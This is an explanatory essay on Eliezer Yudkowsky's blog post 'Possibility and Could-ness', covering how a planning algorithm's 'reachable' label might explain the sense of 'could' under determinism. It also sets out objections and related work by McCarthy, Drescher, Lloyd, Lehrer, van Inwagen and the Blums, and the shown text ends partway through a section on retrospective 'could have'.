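# Yudkowsky's "Possibility and Could-ness": what "could" means for an agent whose choice is determined

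## What question was the post meant to answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Possibility and Could-ness* is a blog post about what people mean when they say they "could" have acted differently. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published it on 14 June 2008, midway through a series on free will. The post argues that "I could do X" describes part of how a mind plans its actions, so choosing doesn't require an exception to the laws of physics. The series first appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias and is now on the forum LessWrong. Brian Tomasik, who read the series that summer, recalls trying and failing to fit Yudkowsky's arguments into an older framework before coming to agree with them.

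Yudkowsky took up free will as a detour on the way to "Friendly AI" (AI with goals that are good for people). He expected someone to object that an AI is a machine, and that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything other than what it did. This objection depends on two premises: a program's output follows from its code and inputs, and choosing requires that one could have done otherwise. If physics runs a brain in the way that code runs a computer, the same reasoning implies that people can't make choices either, so an adequate reply has to cover people as well as machines. That is probably why Yudkowsky's lead example is a person who has rescued a toddler from a burning orphanage and insists that they could have decided not to.

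### The dispute, at the orphanage

Suppose the rescuer stood outside for a while, frightened, before she ran in. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. If determinism is true, the laws and the state of the world a century before the fire fixed everything that happened that morning, including her running in.

People easily confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that if it is true that she will go in, she must go in, whatever she thinks about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, philosophers generally agree that this is a mistake, because truth is not the same as necessity. Under determinism, what she does still depends on her thinking. A determinist can consistently say that if she had been a little more afraid of the fire, the toddler would have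 died.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers disagree about whether that control requires the freedom to do otherwise or some power of self-determination. Compatibilism is the view that free choice can exist even if determinism is true, so the woman can have run in freely even though the distant past fixed that she would. Incompatibilism denies this. Some incompatibilists conclude that nobody chooses freely, others that determinism is false.

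Much of the dispute is about what a sentence like "She could have stayed outside" means. Incompatibilists typically take it to mean that staying outside was possible given exactly the same past and laws of nature, which determinism rules out. On the conditional analysis, it means "She would have stayed outside if she had wanted (or chosen) to." That can be true in a deterministic world, because it describes a case in which her wants were different. The analysis also distinguishes her from a bystander whom the police had handcuffed to a railing, and who would have stayed outside whatever he wanted. Everybody needs that distinction, though philosophers have objected to the analysis, notably over people who could not have wanted anything else.

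Yudkowsky tells readers to replace "I could achieve X" with "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted", and he calls "if I wanted" the key phrase. In the comments he wrote, "Choosing does not require that it be physically possible to have chosen differently." The commenter Robin_Z, who had taken a class on free will, told him that this was almost exactly what philosophers call classical compatibilism. That seems right about his conclusion, but three months earlier Yudkowsky had set himself a different task, which the conclusion alone would not have met.

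### The homework problem

In March 2008, Yudkowsky asked his readers in *Dissolving the Question* to find the kind of mental algorithm that, as felt from the inside, would generate the debate people have about free will. He wanted a "stack trace", a programmer's term for a record of the steps a program is in the middle of carrying out. He told them not to argue that free will exists or doesn't, that it is or isn't compatible with determinism, or that the question has no meaning. He also ruled out evolutionary explanations of why the belief was useful, because they don't explain how a brain produces the intuition.

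Yudkowsky's model was the riddle about whether a tree makes a sound when it falls with nobody around. Even after you prove that the two sides expect to observe exactly the same things, both may still feel that something remains to be settled. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the mind sorts things into categories with something like a network, in which a central node connects to nodes for the observable features. The central node feels like an open question even after you know every feature. He thinks this feeling goes away once you see where it comes from. LessWrong's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* summarizes a companion post as replacing the question "Why do I have free will?" with "Why do I think I have free will?"

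One problem with the swap is that explaining why people believe something doesn't settle whether it is true. A complete account of how my neighbour's eyes and brain produce the belief that there is a table in the room wouldn't show that there is no table. Yudkowsky also holds that a dissolved question leaves no confusion behind, which is a test each person has to apply privately, and he warns that people can believe they have finished when they haven't. Although he started by explaining the intuition, he also took a compatibilist position. By the middle of June he was happy to say that he had "free will" under a suitable definition.

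Yudkowsky developed his answer over several posts, after a long series on quantum physics in which he had defended a deterministic picture of the world. In *Thou Art Physics*, on 6 June, he argued that physics includes people's decisions and does not explain them away. The next day, in *Timeless Control*, he asked how anyone can control a future that physics determines. He guessed that people tacitly imagine a "Determinator", which at 6:00 a.m. writes down what you will choose at 7:00 and, separately, whether the light will be on at 7:02. If that were so, your choice would have no effect on the light. But in physics the state at 6:00 leads to the state at 7:02 only through the state at 7:00, so nobody can compute the later state without also computing the decision in between.

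He also turned the worry round. Grant that the future really is open, and that at 6:30 someone freely saves three toddlers from the orphanage. By 7:30 the rescue lies in the past and nothing can alter it, yet nobody withdraws the credit on the ground that the rescuer can no longer have chosen differently. If a fixed past doesn't cancel freedom, Yudkowsky asked, why should a fixed future? I don't think this moves a careful incompatibilist

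The complaint is that things outside the rescuer settled the choice before the rescuer was born. Nothing in the 7:30 case corresponds to that.

Yudkowsky discussed blame in *Causality and Moral Responsibility*, posted on 13 June. He thought that if an alien had created Lenin, knowing that Lenin would enslave millions, Lenin would still be a jerk. In the comments, he added that the alien would be responsible too. One commenter objected that even compatibilists usually distinguish a person whose character someone implanted from a person whose character merely has causes, and that Yudkowsky had conflated the two.

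The post on "could" followed a day later, and on 15 June *The Ultimate Source* addressed the demand that a free agent be the first origin of its decisions. In that post, the rescuer's parents had taught the rescuer to help people. Yudkowsky denied that this makes the decision the parents', because events have long causal histories and no single true cause. The post on "could" therefore covers the freedom to do otherwise, while *The Ultimate Source* covers self-determination.

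### Nine banned words and a coin

Yudkowsky begins *Possibility and Could-ness* with a rule he calls Rationalist's Taboo, which is to explain what you mean by a troublesome word without using it or its synonyms. In his usual example, Albert and Barry disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound. They have nothing left to dispute once they can't use the word "sound", because Albert then has to say that the tree generates acoustic vibrations and Barry that it generates no auditory experiences.

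Yudkowsky asks what state of the world corresponds to your having been able to leave the toddler in the orphanage, and he bans "could", "possible", "choose", "free", "will", "decide", "can", "able" and "alternative" from the answer. This is surprisingly hard, and he uses a simpler case to show why. Anyone can check whether there are three apples on a table. It is harder to say which arrangement of quarks makes it true that there are three apples and there could be four, and how it differs from three apples where there couldn't be four. He says the difficulty gets worse in a world that contains apples and tables but no agents.

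His second tool is the distinction between a model and the world it models, which he calls the map and the territory. A coin that has landed under someone's hand already shows either heads or tails. You give heads a probability of one half, while a friend who has peeked gives it a probability near one or zero. The coin is the same for both of you, so the one half describes your information. Treating it as a property of the coin is an example of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world.

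Yudkowsky thinks "could" works the same way. People who hear that the world is deterministic translate this as "all actions except one are impossible", which seems to contradict their feeling that they have several options. The contradiction disappears if the options belong to the map, because a plan can include several futures even if the world has only one. The coin example can't establish this by itself, since a property that is hard to describe in terms of quarks might still be real. Yudkowsky calls the apples a clue, and his case depends mainly on identifying the mental process that produces the sense of "could", which he takes to be a planner that marks options as available before it ranks them.

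### McCarthy's robots and Drescher's choice machines

AI researchers had worked on this question before. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, was chiefly interested in machine intelligence by the early 1950s, when he was at Princeton, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024). McCarthy's *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000) has a practical aim. He wanted robots that could represent "I can, but I won't", and he declined to console people distressed by determinism. His definition of "can", which revises one he published with Patrick Hayes in 1969, treats the world as a set of connected automata, devices whose next state is determined by their present state and the signals they receive. An automaton can achieve a result if some sequence of outside signals, sent in place of its own output, would bring that result about.

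McCarthy works through a small example of a deterministic system with three automata, all starting in state 0. Automaton 2 adds incoming signals to its state. Automaton 1 sends it a 2 at the first step, so automaton 2 goes from 0 to 2, and since its state never falls, it is never in state 1. A signal of 1 from automaton 1 would have put it there, so automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but won't. Automaton 3 can't, because whatever it sends, the 2 from automaton 1 takes automaton 2 past state 1.

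What a person "can" do depends on where one draws the boundary between him and his environment. If it is drawn at the joints, he "can" jump over a building, because some sequence of joint motions would do it. Drawing it at the nerves takes the limits of his muscles into account. McCarthy concluded that there is no single best notion of "can", but he thought the broad one was roughly right for a robot that decides by reasoning, since the robot has not yet computed what it will do.

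In a later paper, McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, split the deciding into two parts. The first computes the available actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the preferred consequence and does it. With Result(a, s) for the situation that follows from doing a in situation s, the rule for two actions is:

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise.

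"Greedy John" can take one action that gets him two million dollars or another that gets him one million. He prefers more money, so he takes the first. The list of results determines his action only when combined with the rule that he picks whichever action yields more money. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, groups this with the "two-stage" models of free will that go back to William James.

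McCarthy thought people feel free because they can introspect on the stage where they have identified their options, which is very close to Yudkowsky's diagnosis. But he was stricter about what has free will. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly has no free will in his sense, because it doesn't compare options. Neither does a tic-tac-toe program that looks up each move in a table, even if it plays exactly like one that searches ahead. The program is a problem for Yudkowsky's remark that no decision algorithm can work by directly outputting the only action it can output. An algorithm can do that for a small enough game, although somebody has to work out the table first.

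Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who wrote *Good and Real* (2006), called systems that choose mechanically "choice machines". In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a year after Yudkowsky's post, he described a simulated world whose program determines everything that happens in it. An agent there works out that moving right would get it some fruit and moving left would take it over a cliff. It values the fruit and not the fall, so it goes right. It never moves left, partly because it reasoned about what would happen if it did. Drescher thought the fixed outcome was no more reason to deny that the agent chooses than to deny that a computer adds up a list of numbers. Yudkowsky had made a similar point to his commenters about a calculator.

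The post mentions neither McCarthy nor Drescher, and simple planners were widely known in AI, so the similarity isn't evidence that Yudkowsky borrowed from either of them. Drescher was more explicit than Yudkowsky about what remained to be done. The agent's choice depends on what would happen if it moved left, and Drescher offered intuitions about that "would" but no formal theory.

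## How does a planning algorithm produce "could"?

Some of the earliest AI programs were planners. A programmer gave the planner a starting state, a goal state and a list of actions that each turned one state into another. The planner searched for a series of actions that led from the start to the goal. Yudkowsky based his account of "could" on this kind of program. It is simple enough to follow line by line, and nobody thinks it has a mysterious power of choice.

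One way to search is forward chaining, in which the program begins at the start and keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the program labels each state in the collection "reachable from START". Once the goal has this label, the program has a plan. A planner can also work backwards from the goal, or from both ends at once. Yudkowsky acknowledges that not all planning is forward chaining, so the algorithm is best read as a simplified model of what a brain does.

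The label is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one step to the next. In Yudkowsky's example, if you know the roads from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, you know a route from San Jose to Berkeley, though perhaps not the shortest. You can work this out at home by counting San Francisco as somewhere you could go and checking whether it leads anywhere useful. People do the same thing when they look over a maze and collect the points they know how to reach, and Yudkowsky says that it feels like "I can get there."

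### The "fizzbin" rule

In the comments, Joseph Knecht objected that "reachable" means "able to be reached", and "able" was one of the nine words Yudkowsky had banned. Yudkowsky replied by restating the procedure with a nonsense word:

1. Label every action "fizzbin".
2. Label the reliable consequence of anything that is already fizzbin, and keep track of the actions that led there.
3. If the goal ever gets the label, output the actions on the path to it.

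Knecht didn't think that a new word helped, but the rule does make the procedure exact.

Step 1 gives actions the label without deriving it from anything, because step 2 only passes the label on. This can look like cheating, but if nothing had the label at the start, nothing would ever get it, and the planner would have no paths to search. In Yudkowsky's example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock breaks the window, so you can break the window. Breaking the window gets the label from throwing the rock, which has it from the start. Actions that have the label from the start are called primitive actions. Yudkowsky warns readers not to think at this point about how it feels to be able to throw a rock, and to think instead of a simple program with a list of outputs.

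### An agent on a cliff top

This example borrows the banana and cliff from the post but is otherwise invented. An agent on a cliff top can take one of three actions: eat a banana, jump, or walk to a road. A bus takes anybody standing at the road to town. In the agent's model, having eaten the banana is worth 5, lying at the foot of the cliff is worth −1,000, standing at the road is worth 0, and being in town is worth 8. The model also contains an island worth 50, but no action or event in the model leads there.

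| Round | What gets the label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | eat, jump, walk | They are actions |
| 1 | banana eaten, foot of the cliff, at the road | Each is the consequence of an action |
| 2 | in town | The bus goes there from the road |
| 3 | nothing new | The labelling stops |

If the town were the only goal, the program could stop after round 2 and output the path. Here it has several outcomes to rank, so it finishes labelling and then compares the labelled ones. Eating leads to an outcome worth 5, jumping to one worth −1,000, and walking and then taking the bus to one worth 8. The program outputs "walk". The island would have been worth far more than the town, but the program didn't consider it in the comparison because it never got the label.

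The program gave "jump" the label in round 0, before it had checked any values. It can never output "jump" with these values, because −1,000 is less than 8. But without the label, the program wouldn't have traced where jumping leads and would have had no basis for ranking it last.

The labels describe the program's model, which may be wrong. If the bus company had closed the route last week, the program would still label the town reachable. One of Yudkowsky's commenters pointed out that people often label physically impossible things reachable, and that many accidental injuries and deaths result. The model is also much simpler than the world. McCarthy said the same of his own formalism, in which the situations an agent compares are approximations it uses for deciding, not full states of the world.

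### Ruling out states in bulk

A planner that tries everything wastes most of its effort, and people can often see that a whole class of attempts will fail. The post shows this with a puzzle in which the reader has to cover at least one of three boards with dominoes. Each board is missing one cell, leaving 24 cells for 12 dominoes. If you started laying dominoes on the first board, every partial covering would be a new reachable state. After a while you'd notice that you never finished, but you wouldn't know whether to keep trying.

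If the cells are coloured alternately grey and yellow, like a chessboard, every domino covers one cell of each colour, so 12 dominoes cover 12 grey cells and 12 yellow ones. Only the third board has equal numbers of each. A five-by-five board, for example, has 13 cells of the corner colour and 12 of the other. Removing a cell of the corner colour leaves 12 of each, but removing one of the other colour leaves 13 and 11, which no arrangement of dominoes can cover. The colouring therefore rules out two of the three boards before any dominoes are placed. It doesn't prove that the third can be covered, so you still have to look for a covering.

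Yudkowsky stressed that the person solving the puzzle had to invent the colouring, and he wrote in 2008 that planning programs weren't good at this. Standard solvers for logic problems still struggle with a close relative of his puzzle, which asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that one solver's proof that they can't, for a 20 by 20 board, took over 65 million clauses, while the colouring argument takes a few lines.

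However, AI can now supply the missing insight. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent write hundreds of solvers, each for one family of problems, at an average cost of $37. Many recover structure that the logical encoding had hidden. One recognises problems about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that they have no solution, since they require more rooks than the rows can hold. Another solved all five of its test problems about chessboards with missing corners, while the baseline solved two.

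Physical impossibility also rules out many states at once. Classical mechanics implies that no collection of gears can drive a car forever without fuel, so an inventor can ignore every clever arrangement of gears and work on batteries. Yudkowsky concludes that the mind has a second label for states it has ruled out, which he writes in code as `worldState.possible == 0`.

This second label causes the trouble over free will. People who hear that the world is deterministic apply the label to every action but one, although all the actions are already labeled reachable. The two kinds of impossibility differ. The gears will fail whatever the inventor does, just as the dominoes will fail wherever you put them, but the agent on the cliff stays put because of how its own comparison comes out. It can't shorten the search by using the fact that it won't jump, since it would have to finish the search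 to learn that.

### From the label to the feeling

Yudkowsky argues that when a brain runs something like this procedure, the person experiences the reachable label as "could". Without noticing the label, people commit the mind projection fallacy and mistake a search space with several labelled states for a world with several open possibilities. Someone on the cliff top would say that the road, the banana and the drop were all real options, and would be surprised to hear that this described a stage in a calculation.

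The post offers no experiments showing that brains plan this way. Its evidence is that the rule reproduces how people use "could", and that readers can recognise the feeling in themselves when they look over a maze. Yudkowsky also assumes, without explaining why, that running a procedure can feel like something, and tries to explain only why the feeling has this content.

### Why the program can't print its answer straight away

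If the program on the cliff always outputs "walk", a programmer could replace it with a single line that prints "walk", but somebody would have to make the comparison first, as with the tic-tac-toe table. The short program could also give the wrong output if anything changed. If the value of the banana rose to 9, the original would output "eat", but the replacement would still print "walk".

A program that decides by consequences has to consider its possible outputs one at a time. Roughly as Yudkowsky puts it, if the output were A, X would follow, and if it were B, Y would follow; Y ranks higher, so the program returns B. All but one of these suppositions are counterfactual. (He told Knecht that working out what "would follow" requires surgery on a causal graph, an idea that became central to his later decision theory.) Until the comparison ends, nothing in the program's memory indicates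 which supposition is true.

A later post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, argues that even a cleverer program can't, in general, look up its own answer first. Suppose a subroutine could correctly predict any program's output. You could then write a program that calls the subroutine on itself and outputs something other than the prediction, so no subroutine can be right about every program. The post's author doesn't endorse the post as a whole, but this part is a standard form of argument, close to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

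The physicist Seth Lloyd added a time limit in *A Turing test for free will* (2013). He numbered all the programs that answer yes-or-no problems, which he called deciders, and supposed that they have a time T in which to answer. Let f(d, k) be a method that predicts, also within T, what decider d will answer to problem k. Define a decider g that answers problem k with the opposite of f(k, k). If f is fast enough, g also finishes within T, so g has a number on the list. When g is given its own number as the problem, f(g, g) is by definition the answer g gives, but g gives the opposite of f(g, g). This contradiction shows that no such f exists, so any general method of predicting deciders must sometimes take longer than they take to decide. Lloyd concluded that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

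Many decisions are still easy for somebody to predict. For years, Lloyd and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. She didn't need a method that works for all deciders, because she had seen him order many times.

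In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) conjectured a stronger result, that reproducing what a process does will typically require an almost exact step-by-step simulation of it, however long the simulation takes, but they could not settle it. Yudkowsky's remark that "You can't save on computing power that way" is therefore safe for a program that has to cope with new situations, but doubtful for a man who always has the same lunch. His explanation of "could" needs only the weaker point that a person who is still comparing options doesn't yet have the result, which was true of Lloyd at Josie's regardless of what his wife knew.

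An agent's choice isn't random just because the agent doesn't yet know what it will choose. Yudkowsky thought that people who decided randomly would hardly be in control of what they did, because control requires their reasons to determine what they do.

### "If I wanted"

A state is labeled reachable if some chain of actions and consequences leads to it. The label doesn't show whether the agent will take those actions, which depends on what the agent values. This is why Yudkowsky insists on adding "if I wanted" to "I could".

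In the cliff example, if the value of lying at the foot of the cliff rises from −1,000 to 10, the same program with the same labels outputs "jump". If the value of the island rises from 50 to a million instead, the program still outputs "walk". The agent could jump if it wanted to, but it couldn't get to the island however much it wanted to. Handcuffs, unlike an aversion to falling, would limit what the agent could do. If the police had cuffed the agent to a railing and the program's list of actions reflected this, the list would contain neither "walk" nor "jump". The town would lose its label, and the program would output "eat" whatever the town's value.

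With this in hand, Yudkowsky says that a person can consistently accept both of these statements:

- "I could jump off the cliff."
- "It is physically impossible for me to jump off the cliff."

The first is true from the person's own point of view, because jumping is one of the primitive actions. The second is true for every observer if physics determines that the person's deliberation won't end in a jump. The reason may be a complicated fact about what that brain will and won't choose, rather than something simple like a fence.

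Yudkowsky also tried a third-person version, in which "NonSuicidalGuy" could jump off the cliff although it is impossible that he will hit the ground. A commenter noticed that this doesn't follow, since somebody could push him off. The example works if the second statement says only that he won't jump. Yudkowsky admitted that the two statements sound odd together and that one would have to be very careful to use such a definition consistently.

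People use "can" less carefully in ordinary speech. McCarthy observed that they often drop the options with obviously bad consequences before comparing the rest, and then treat only the remaining options as things they can do. Someone asked about a dropped option may say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because …", using "could" for the full list of options and "can't" for the shortened one.

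"Could" has another ambiguity that is easier to miss. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means that a heart attack has some small probability. "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to" means that the speaker can bring one about by acting, which is false for most people. According to *Possibility and Could-ness*, the two senses feel alike because a person who is still weighing an action also gives it at least a small probability; otherwise investigating it would be pointless. One commenter suggested that both sentences describe what would happen if the starting conditions were different. In the first, the difference is outside the person's deliberation, such as a clot in an artery, and in the second it is in the deliberation itself.

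At Josie's, whether Lloyd could order something else depends on the sense of "could." Lloyd's wife might have said, "He couldn't possibly order anything else," meaning that she gave it almost no chance. Lloyd might have said, "I could order anything on the menu," and been right as well, because the kitchen would have cooked whatever he asked for.

### When people feel free

In *The Ultimate Source*, posted the day after the post on "could", Yudkowsky used the same two ingredients to explain the feeling of freedom. You feel free when several options have the primitive label and you don't yet know which one you will take. He adds that you must expect no interference with any of them, and must be in the middle of judging their consequences by your emotions and morals. The feeling should disappear when any of these conditions fails, as when a jail cell takes away your options, or when a decision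 is so overwhelmingly forced that you never wonder what you will do.

The same account explains why people suspect that they have a power of choice beyond all their motives. The rescuer at the orphanage may reflect that she would have stayed out if she had needed to run next door to prevent a nuclear war. A burning orphanage evidently doesn't compel her to enter, so it seems that she must have made an extra decision to let her sympathy win. Yudkowsky answers that whichever motive she examines, overriding it is still labeled reachable, so no single motive seems to be in control. But another of her motives, the wish to prevent a war, would have overridden her sympathy. He compares the mistake to arguing that because no single neuron controls your choice against all the others, your neurons together don't control it.

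On this account, a person can truthfully say "I could" without feeling free. Someone who walks along a cliff path with no thought of jumping has no uncertainty about whether they will jump and no sense of having made a choice. If asked whether they could have jumped, they will still say yes, because jumping was always on their list of available actions.

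## Does the account explain possibility, or assume it?

In the comments on *Possibility and Could-ness*, Joseph Knecht repeatedly objected that the word "reachable" brings "able" back into the explanation. Replacing it with the nonsense word "fizzbin" didn't change his mind. He argued that the labeling rule still relies on possibility, because it divides states into those that can be labeled and those that can't. If a second search has to explain that possibility, and a third search the next, the explanation never ends. If it ends in something built into the brain, then possibility is really that built-in thing, and the search hasn't explained it.

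Nick Tarleton answered that the algorithm is deterministic and labels some things but not others. The program on the cliff top labels the road and the town but not the island, and nobody needs to ask what else it was possible for it to label. Yudkowsky compared this to explaining "number" without using the word, by describing a rule for moving pebbles in and out of a bucket as sheep leave the fold and return. Richard Hollerith asked Knecht whether a longer version of the pebble story was circular too. Knecht said it was a valid reduction because it matched one group of things with another and used no concept of number. By that standard, the labelling procedure also seems to be a valid reduction.

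The list of primitive actions still poses a problem because it depends on a counterfactual. A planner with "fly" on its list would make plans that fail, so the list has to match the body. "Walk" belongs on it because the legs would move if the program output "walk". The rule also has to trace what would follow from actions that the agent mostly won't take, which is why Yudkowsky conceded that the rule needs surgery on a causal graph.

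So the account replaces "could" with "would". This helps explain the feeling, since a program can compute a "would" from its model without having any concept of ability. But it only partly explains what makes "She could have stayed outside" true. The model's prediction about an action nobody took may be right or wrong, and the labelling rule doesn't explain what makes it right.

### "If I wanted" and "if 1 = 2"

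Knecht also objected to the phrase "if I wanted". He argued that if determinism is true and you didn't want to jump, then you couldn't have wanted to, just as 1 couldn't have equalled 2. A conditional whose "if" clause has to be false is trivially true, whatever follows it. The agent on the cliff could then reach either the town or the island "if it wanted", so the phrase would no longer distinguish the two.

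Yudkowsky replied that it is immediately obvious that 1 isn't 2, whereas you don't know which decision is determined until you have made it. "Apart from that, no difference," he wrote. This concedes too much. Most people don't know offhand whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, but none of them thinks they could choose whether it is. The rescuer's ignorance also ends once she has decided, but that evening she still says that she could have stayed outside the orphanage.

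Tarleton's better reply was that you can coherently imagine someone who is Joseph Knecht except that he doesn't want to save children from burning orphanages, but you can't coherently imagine that 1 equals 2. In a planner, a different want is a different stored number, and changing that number can make the agent jump but can't get the agent to the island. Under determinism, the different want conflicts with the actual past and the laws of nature, but we can still coherently suppose it.

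This works for people because we can imagine them wanting something else and still recognise them. It works less well for a program whose code and input, including its values, are all fixed. Its output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returned something else is much more like supposing that 1 = 2 than like supposing that a person had wanted something else.

### Moves that a program skips

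The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that we regard many actions as possible that our brains never list, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Clever algorithms list very few options. He asked whether more choices are "possible" for an algorithm that takes exponential time than for one that takes polynomial time, which would make free will depend on inefficiency. Yudkowsky didn't answer him in the thread.

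Suppose two chess programs face the same position, with 30 legal moves. One traces the consequences of all 30. The other is faster because it immediately discards 24 moves that give away a piece for no obvious gain, and traces only the remaining six. Both play the same move. It would be strange to conclude that the slower program had 30 options and the faster one had six.

The post's rule avoids this conclusion for moves if both programs start by listing the legal ones, since actions get the label before any search. A discarded move keeps its label, even though the program never finds out where it leads. But the rule doesn't avoid the conclusion for later positions. If the slow program discovers that one of the 24 moves forces a draw, it labels the draw reachable, and the fast program doesn't. "I could force a draw" would then be true for one player and false for the other in the same position.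 People are an even harder case for the rule, because nobody had a list of actions that included the clown suit before Aaronson mentioned it.

Aaronson suggested talking about the space of states instead of the algorithm that searches it. The rules of chess determine the legal moves whichever program is playing, so an option could be anything the search would label if it got that far. This seems to be the right correction, although it adds another "would", and nobody has written down the rules that generate a person's options. Yudkowsky's definition, that could-ness is "what it feels like to have found a chain of actions", still describes the feeling, but it is too narrow to settle what somebody could do.

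### Mars and the wired table

A commenter called poke thought that the post's notion of possibility was just ignorance of psychology. Poke compared it to somebody who knows no celestial mechanics saying that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit. After learning the mechanics, that person could still insist that Mars could be anywhere "if it wanted to". That only means that Mars would be somewhere else if Mars were different, which poke wrote "gets you exactly nothing".

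However, the position of Mars doesn't depend on a comparison of the places where it might be. If you tell the agent on the cliff that the bus has stopped running, it will eat the banana instead of walking to the road, but information can't change Mars's path in this way. When a friend says you could take the bus if you wanted, you learn that your own preferences will determine whether you take it. The comparison with Mars does show that "it would, if it were different" can't be all we mean by a choice, since that is true of everything.

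Tom McCabe answered Yudkowsky's question about the three apples by comparing two kitchen tables. One is ordinary, and there could be a fourth apple on it. The other is wired to a detonator that will set off 10 kg of C4 explosive if the weight on the table increases, so there couldn't be a fourth apple on it. The tables differ physically, and the difference doesn't involve an agent. McCabe added that you have to exclude cases in which somebody has disabled the detonator. People choose which cases to exclude, but the answer then depends on the wiring.

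Another commenter, James, compared the challenge to asking which note corresponds to the C major scale. TheAncientGeek later explained what was wrong with the challenge. A snapshot of the world contains no possibilities, but it also contains no necessity or determinism, because all three depend on the laws that take one state to the next. If absence from a snapshot showed that possibility was only in the map, it would show the same about determinism, which Yudkowsky takes to be a feature of the world.

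The apple example therefore doesn't show that possibility is in the mind, and "could" can apply where there is no agent. The planner still plausibly explains one use of the word, as in "I could walk away."

### People who can't want to

Robin_Z, who recognised classical compatibilism in the post, had once held that view and abandoned it. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer published a well-known counterexample to its conditional analysis, which says that "he can" means "he would if he chose". Somebody offers a bowl of red sweets to a man who has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. He can't bring himself to choose one. His hand works, so he would take a sweet if he chose to. But he can't take one, so the analysis is wrong.

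Two people are standing on the cliff top. One has an ordinary wish to go on living, and the other is so terrified of heights that nothing could make her want to jump. A planner labels "jump" as reachable in both cases, and each would jump if she wanted to. Yet many people would say only the first could jump.

It makes sense to take "jump" off her list of options, as if she were handcuffed, if the terror freezes her muscles, but not if it stops her from wanting to jump. Another commenter, Tiiba, suggested the better test of whether reasons, threats or incentives could get the person to act differently. If the cliff top caught fire and there was deep water below, the first person would jump and the second would stay and burn. Tiiba called a kleptomaniac a prisoner of his own body, and said a man who can be scared into not stealing is free to a degree.

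Tiiba's test concerns how a person's wants respond to reasons, which the labelling rule doesn't cover. Lehrer's example therefore seems decisive against "if I wanted" as a definition of ability. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's explanation of the feeling, because the man with the sweets might well think he could take one if he wanted to.

### The judge who kept his hand down

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument is the best-known argument for incompatibilism. In his 1975 version, a judge can spare a criminal from execution by raising his hand. After calm deliberation, the judge does not raise it.

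1. If determinism is true, the state of the world before the judge was born, together with the laws of nature, implies that he keeps his hand down.
2. So if he had raised it, either that earlier state or the laws would have been different.
3. So if he could have raised it, he could have made it false that the world had that past and those laws.
4. Nobody can do that, because nobody can change the distant past or the laws of nature.
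5. So he couldn't have raised his hand.

The post doesn't discuss this argument, but its rule conflicts with step 3. Raising the hand gets the label, and so do its consequences, such as the criminal's survival. A different past doesn't get the label because it isn't a consequence of raising the hand, even if somebody who knew the laws could infer it from the raised hand. The philosopher David Lewis similarly replied that you may be able to do something even though, if you did it, a law would have been broken, and that this doesn't mean you are able to break a law.

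An incompatibilist can accept all of this and reply that the argument concerns what the judge had the power to do, not labels in a planner. On that view, the label explains only why he thought he had a choice. The post shows how a compatibilist can reject step 3 without contradiction, but it gives an incompatibilist little reason to do so.

### The same mechanism without free will

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum describe much the same process as Yudkowsky and conclude that nobody has free will. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they imagine a robot whose brain is a "Conscious Turing Machine". Many processors compete to put a piece of information on a small stage, and the machine broadcasts the winning piece to all the processors, which makes it a conscious thought. When the robot plays chess, some processors suggest moves and others work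 out where those moves lead. Meanwhile, the robot knows that it has options but doesn't yet know which one it will take.

The Blums define free will as "the ability to violate physics", which nothing has. For them, the feeling of free will is the conscious comparison of options, and the exercise of free will is choosing the option that seems best. They think the feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that picking one will take more computation. They disagree with Seth Lloyd, who had argued that unpredictability produces it.

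Defenders of free will and Yudkowsky seem to disagree mainly about a word. Few of them claim to violate physics, and those who reject determinism usually say that the laws of physics leave more than one outcome open. The same problem came up in the thread when Yudkowsky insisted that a determined choice is "still a choice". Hopefully Anonymous replied that you could list the same facts and end with "It's not a choice!"

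Knecht thought people should drop the word, as scientists had dropped "caloric", the fluid they once thought heat was made of. He asked whether Yudkowsky would still be choosing, and still be responsible, if somebody installed hardware in his brain that ran their deliberations instead of his. Jadagul answered that Yudkowsky would then no longer exist. The Blums' less drastic answer is to count a decision as autonomous if the machine makes it on the basis of what it knows, even under threat of death, but not if an outside operator has installed a processor that always wins the competition. That distinction depends on where the control comes from, which a planner's labels don't record.

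The commenter Doly wondered why thinking hard feels different from walking home on autopilot if both are algorithms. In the Blums' model, hard thinking reaches the stage, while a practised skill such as riding a bike mostly doesn't. This may explain which processes a person notices, but neither the model nor the post explains why any process or label should feel like something.

### "Could have", looking back

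A forward-chaining planner starts from the present. Once the rescuer has come out with the toddler, no action leads to a world in which she stayed outside, so under the rule the planner doesn't label that world reachable. But people mostly ask about free will in the past tense, such as whether she could have stayed outside.

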